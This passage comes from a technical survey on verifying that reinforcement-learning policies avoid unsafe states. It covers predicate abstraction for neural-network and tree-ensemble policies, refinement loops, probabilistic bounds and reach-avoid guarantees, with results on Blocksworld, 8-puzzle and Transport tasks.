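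A policy that must work from every initial state has to succeed in all mazes. To test this, the program must choose a maze as well as a run, and the abstract program adds further choices through its optional rules. For the naive policy, mDASPAR found a real failure after a few refinements. mDASPAR needed only part of a maze to show this failure, in which the agent enters a dead end, steps left to get out, and then moves right and enters it again.

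For the right-hand rule, the many combinations of mazes and moves produced so many spurious runs that mDASPAR had to restore the entire original grid before it found a real failure. Separating the cells on the agent's path is enough to refute the rule in one maze, but the same abstraction produces spurious runs in another maze, where the agent loops along a different path. Sarıbatur concludes that only the full grid gives a faithful refutation in every maze where the rule fails. She leaves open which policies and environments would allow a single coarser abstraction to do this.

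## Policies that are neural networks

In the earlier examples, an engineer wrote the policies as rules, which mention the facts that the agent's choices depend on. Many policies are now neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A training program tries actions, collects rewards for good results, and adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network chooses well. The trained network is still a function from states to actions, but an engineer cannot tell from the weights which facts are safe to drop or whether the network chooses the same action throughout a group of states.

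Abstraction still works, but finding out whether an abstract step exists now involves reasoning about the network.

### A query for each abstract step

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduces policy predicate abstraction. Each state assigns each variable a whole number from a limited range. The network has one input per variable and one output per action, and the policy selects the action with the largest output, so every plan is a single action. An action may have several possible outcomes. The engineer groups the states by predicates such as x ≥ 3 or x ≤ y.

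To decide whether an action can lead from group A to group B, the tool asks a solver whether there is a state s that meets three conditions:

1. s belongs to A.
2. The action is possible in s and has an outcome in B.
3. In s, the network's output for this action is larger than its other outputs.

Ordinary predicate abstraction checks whether an action can lead from one group of states to another, but not whether the policy chooses that action. In an example from the paper, x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action that is possible when x ≥ y reduces x by 1. This action can lead from the group x ≥ y to the group x < y only if x and y are equal and at least 1, which leaves five states, from (1,1) to (5,5). The step therefore exists in ordinary predicate abstraction, but with a neural network as the policy, it exists only if the network chooses this action in at least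 one of the five states.

Real groups contain too many states to try each one, so the query has to describe the network itself. Each hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The query needs a two-case constraint for each ReLU. Two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each give 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, although many of these cannot occur.

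Z3, a general-purpose solver, was far too slow for these queries. Vinzent and colleagues therefore let the variables take any real values, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. If a query has no solution in real numbers, it has none in whole numbers, so the step does not exist. If Marabou returns a solution with x = 2.5, the tool runs it twice more, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and keeps splitting in this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules them all out. The tool can save time by accepting the first real-number solution and keeping the step. This may add steps that no original state allows, but it never removes a step that exists, so a proof of safety remains valid.

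### Results with predicates chosen by hand

The check looks for a run that leads from a start state to an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues tested it on four kinds of task:

- **Racetrack:** a car must not hit a wall. There are 1,000 start states and the actions are deterministic.
- **Blocksworld:** an agent moves 6 or 8 blocks, and the number of blocks on the table must stay within a limit.
- **8-puzzle:** an agent slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain tile positions.
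- **Transport:** a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not be too heavily loaded when it crosses.

In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, moving a block or tile may fail, which increases the cost recorded for it. Only some policies take these costs into account. For each task, the researchers trained three networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each check was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

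The predicates were supplied by hand, and more were added until every state had its own group. This allowed a comparison with ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and includes every step that any action allows. With few predicates, taking the network into account made the check slower, because each group covered a wide range of inputs and the queries were hard. With more predicates, the queries became easier, and the policy ruled out so many steps that far fewer groups were reachable. In Racetrack and Blocksworld, checking the policy was then faster than ignoring it.

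In Blocksworld, the method proved the policy safe from every initial group once the predicates captured everything except the costs. In the 8-puzzle, it proved the policy safe from 4,839 of 4,900 initial groups. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until every state had its own group, so abstraction did not help there.

Explicit enumeration, which follows the policy from every start state through every outcome, checked each Racetrack policy in under a second. It ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

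The third competitor was bounded model checking, which asks whether there is an unsafe run of a given length and then tries longer ones. Each query contains a copy of the network for every step of the run. The results were:

| Task | Shortest unsafe run found | Longest length checked with 16, 32 and 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3 steps, for all three networks | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | none | 6, 5, 4 |
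| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | none | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | 2 steps, with 16 neurons | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | none | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1 step, with 16 and 32 neurons | 2, 1, 0 |

Bounded checking is useful for finding short unsafe runs, but it cannot show that a policy is safe beyond the lengths it has checked, and with these networks it can check very few steps. Policy predicate abstraction avoids this problem because each of its queries contains only one copy of the network.

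### Choosing the predicates automatically

The 2022 results depended on well-chosen predicates. With too few or too many, the check was often infeasible. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with a refinement loop that starts with no predicates at all. When the abstract system contains an unsafe run, the tool checks it in two stages:

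1. It ignores the network and looks for an original run that takes the same actions from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the failure is spurious, and the tool adds predicates for the condition that could not be met.
2. If it finds such a run, it evaluates the network on each state in it. If the network chooses the required action every time, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the tool refines the abstraction at the first state where the network chooses something else.

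These stages correspond to the two causes of a broken step that Saribatur and Eiter described for policies written as rules: the transition does not exist, or the policy does not choose the action.

Suppose the original run reaches the state x = 2, y = 5, where the network chooses the wrong action. Suppose also that the abstract step exists only because the network chooses the right action at x = 4, y = 5. The tool can use witness splitting, which separates the two states with the predicate x < 4. It can instead separate the first state from all others by adding x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 6. Either way, it carries the new predicates back along the run. If the previous action added 1 to x, then x < 4 after the action means x < 3 before it, so the tool also adds x < 3.

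Ideally, the new predicates would follow the boundary between the states where the network chooses a given action and those where it does not. Vinzent and colleagues left this for future work and approximated the boundary with simple comparisons. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues returned to the problem in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*.

The second stage tests only one run of the original system, although other runs may take the same actions. The tool may therefore treat a real failure as spurious and refine the abstraction unnecessarily. This slows verification but cannot cause a wrong verdict, because the tool reports that a policy is safe only when the abstract system has no unsafe run. The procedure eventually ends because every round separates at least two states that previously shared a group.

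The team tested the tool on 27 networks, leaving out Racetrack because it is easy to enumerate. With witness splitting, the verdicts and running times in seconds were:

| Task | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 9 | safe, 13 | safe, 82 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 255 | safe, 281 | safe, 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 29,156 | undecided | undecided |
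| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | unsafe, 281 | safe, 39,868 | safe, 42,286 |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 370 | safe, 604 | safe, 25,081 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 2,413 | safe, 1,324 | undecided |
| 8 blocks, with costs | unsafe, 169 | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | unsafe, 8,039 | undecided | undecided |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 | unsafe, 64 | unsafe, 1 |

The tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and ran out of time or memory on the other 7. It first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates, so it finds an unsafe abstract run sooner if there is one. Without this ordering, it settled only 13 of the 27 policies instead of 20.

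For comparison, the researchers translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker. None of its methods proved any policy safe. nuXmv was faster on three of the six unsafe policies, but on Transport the new tool took about a second for the smallest network, while nuXmv took at least four minutes. All six unsafe runs were at most four steps long.

### Policies made of decision trees

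The method also works for policies that are not neural networks, as long as some solver can answer the queries. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues applied it to ensembles of decision trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x < 3, and outputs a score. The policy adds up the scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

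For these queries they used Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, so they turned other constraints into extra trees. For the constraint y − x = 3, the extra trees subtract a large penalty from the action's score in every state that violates it, such as one where x = 1 and y = 3. The action can then have the highest score only in states that satisfy the constraint. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but most constraints in these queries contain only a few.

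Jain and colleagues trained the trees to imitate neural policies. On their tasks, which included a logistics problem from Airbus and a small robot with real-valued state variables, the trees performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Researchers had previously checked whether the same robot would ever decide to drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it would ever hit a wall k steps away, which requires reasoning about a whole run.

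*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) presents a competitive method for tree ensembles that does not group states. It represents sets of states exactly with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that can describe very large sets. The method starts with all the initial states and repeatedly computes every state that the policy can reach next, until it finds an unsafe state or no new states appear. Translating the whole policy into diagrams beforehand took most of the time, so the best version translates only what it needs for the states it has just reached.

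This version settled 27 of 30 policies, compared with 26 for policy predicate abstraction, and was often much faster. For one policy with six blocks, it took 12 seconds instead of 2,118. Other versions of the program settled two more policies. The sets are exact, so the program never reports a spurious failure. However, the translation relies on the structure of decision trees, and these results do not extend to neural networks.

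### Adding probabilities

Some networks return a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. Such a network usually gives every action at least a small probability. A check that ignores probabilities would have to treat every action as possible, and it would reject the policy if any sequence of actions, however unlikely, led to a failure.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with this by giving each action a range of probabilities in each group. The method works as follows:

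1. Start with groups that cover the initial states.
2. Split each group into parts within which the network's probabilities are similar.
3. For each part and each action, use an optimisation program to find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network assigns to the action.
4. Compute the group of states to which the action may lead, and repeat for k steps.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a transition system whose steps have ranges of probabilities. Solving it for the worst case gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within k steps.

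For example, suppose a car approaching an obstacle must brake at each of three decisions to avoid a crash, and the network brakes with a probability between 0.9 and 0.99 throughout the relevant groups. The upper bound on the probability of a crash is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, although the true probability could be as low as 3 percent. Splitting the groups narrows the ranges and brings the bound closer to the true value.

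In other cases, the network always chooses the same action in a given state, but the environment's response is random. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the earlier method to such environments without limiting the number of steps. The engineer specifies the highest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state. If an action also has outcomes without known probabilities, the check assumes the worst case.

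The tool now has to collect unsafe runs until their combined probability exceeds the limit, because a single run is no longer enough to show that a policy fails. This creates a new kind of spurious failure. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the abstract system has two unsafe runs from the same initial group, each with a probability of 0.3, so that together they exceed the limit. If one run is possible only from state s and the other only from state t, the probability of failure is 0.3 from either state, and the policy is acceptable. The tool then has to separate s from t.

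The tool can also find upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure by trying different limits. Vinzent and colleagues report that it found informative bounds on probabilistic versions of their earlier tasks, while existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of those versions.

### Training the network on groups of states

All these methods start with a trained network and group states to suit it. In a design from 2021, the engineer instead chooses the groups first, and the training program replaces each state with its abstract state before passing it to the network. The network therefore receives the same input for every state in a group and returns the same action. The reward still depends on the original state and the chosen action.

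This guarantees the condition P(s) = P(h(s)) from the section on grouping states. The tool can find the policy's choice for a whole group by evaluating the network once, without using a solver to analyze its neurons. The network also becomes less sensitive to small input errors, because a slightly wrong measurement often falls in the same group as the correct one.

However, the agent cannot respond to differences between states in the same group. There may be no good policy if the groups are too coarse, and the check takes a lot of computation if they are too fine. The design also does not remove spurious failures that come from the environment. In the eight-cell corridor, a network trained on the groups {1–4}, {5–7} and {8} would learn to go right, but a check of AF goal would still report the same false loops.

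### Safe policies that never reach the goal

Several of these papers verify a property called reach-avoid, which, despite its name, does not require the agent to reach its goal. Jain and colleagues say that a policy violates the property if some run reaches an unsafe state without first passing through a goal state. Schubert and Höller give the corresponding formula in temporal logic, using a "weak until", which means that the agent must avoid unsafe states for as long as it has not reached the goal, even if it never does. A robot that stands still forever in a safe place satisfies the property. So does the search robot that moves back and forth between two corners, provided that neither corner nor the route between them is unsafe.

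The 2022 method also counts runs that end in a dead end as safe. The network may choose an action that is impossible in the current state, which stops the run. A stopped run never reaches an unsafe state, so a network that always chose impossible actions would count as safe. In practice, engineers often restrict the agent to the best action among those that are possible. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extends the method to policies with this restriction. The restriction makes the queries more complicated, but after several improvements the check was nearly as fast as without it. The only remaining dead ends are states in which no action is possible.

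One could in principle use the same abstract systems to check AF goal, since their steps come only from the policy's own choices. False loops would still be a problem. In Blocksworld, where a move may fail at every attempt, the engineer would also have to add a fairness assumption.

The methods therefore give different guarantees:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Does it include reaching the goal? |
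|---|---|---|
| Policy predicate abstraction, for networks or trees | No run reaches an unsafe state before the goal | no |
| Search with binary decision diagrams | The same | no |
| Interval Markov decision processes | The probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is below a bound | no |
| Probabilistic policy predicate abstraction | The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a bound | no |
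| Training on groups of states | The property that the engineer checks in the abstract system | yes, if the engineer checks for it |

Other research does consider whether an agent reaches the goal, but usually in terms of probability. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that must learn how an unknown environment behaves, and studies the probability that they reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Vinzent and colleagues also mention work by Žikelić and others (2023), who train policies for continuous systems with random disturbances, together with a certificate for reaching a target and avoiding unsafe states.

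These certificates resemble the progress measures for the corridor. A Lyapunov function, for example, is a quantity that decreases as a system approaches a target state. A correct certificate removes the need to enumerate the runs. But when a neural network represents the certificate, that network must be verified too.

### Single decisions and whole runs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly in front of it, and its distance sensor is slightly inaccurate. The tool checks that the network does not choose "forward" for any reading within the range of error. This check needs no model of the environment, but it does not cover what happens after that decision, so a robot that turned left and right in front of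 the obstacle forever would pass.

Only three of the methods in the survey's main comparison analyze more than one step. The survey lists task completion as a property one might verify, but the comparison covers only robustness to disturbed inputs, safety, and finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action.

That last task can take much longer to do exactly than approximately, even for single decisions. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. An approximate method called PREMAP found about 91 percent of them in 13 seconds, and a method based on sampling found about as many in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. An engineer can use a partial list to decide where the network needs more training, but not to prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

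Checking whole runs takes much more computation. Tools that follow sets of states through time over-approximate at every step, so their results become less precise as runs get longer, and splitting the sets to restore precision adds further computation. Marzari and colleagues point out that these checks have no standard benchmarks, which makes the methods hard to compare.

Most methods for whole runs also assume that the engineer knows at least approximately how the environment behaves. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this as a limitation of policy predicate abstraction, which needs both the network's weights and a formal model of the task. A proof does not cover possible events that the model leaves out.

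Recurrent networks raise a further difficulty because their choices depend on a hidden state as well as on the current observation. The hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed so far, and the tool has to determine which hidden states can arise. Existing abstractions usually include some that no sequence of observations could produce, and these can cause spurious failures. Grouping the search robot's states by its current view caused the same problem, but there the engineer could add a record of what the robot had seen. The numbers in a hidden state have no such readable meaning, and Marzari and colleagues describe identifying the possible hidden states as an open problem.

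Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are even harder to verify. Many techniques for ReLU networks do not apply to them directly, because transformers do not consist only of neurons with two simple cases. They also take a history of varying length as input rather than a fixed set of variables. Marzari and colleagues conclude that existing abstractions neither scale to transformers nor accurately represent their use of past observations. An agent built on a language model presents both difficulties, even in a grid or puzzle with a complete formal model of the environment.
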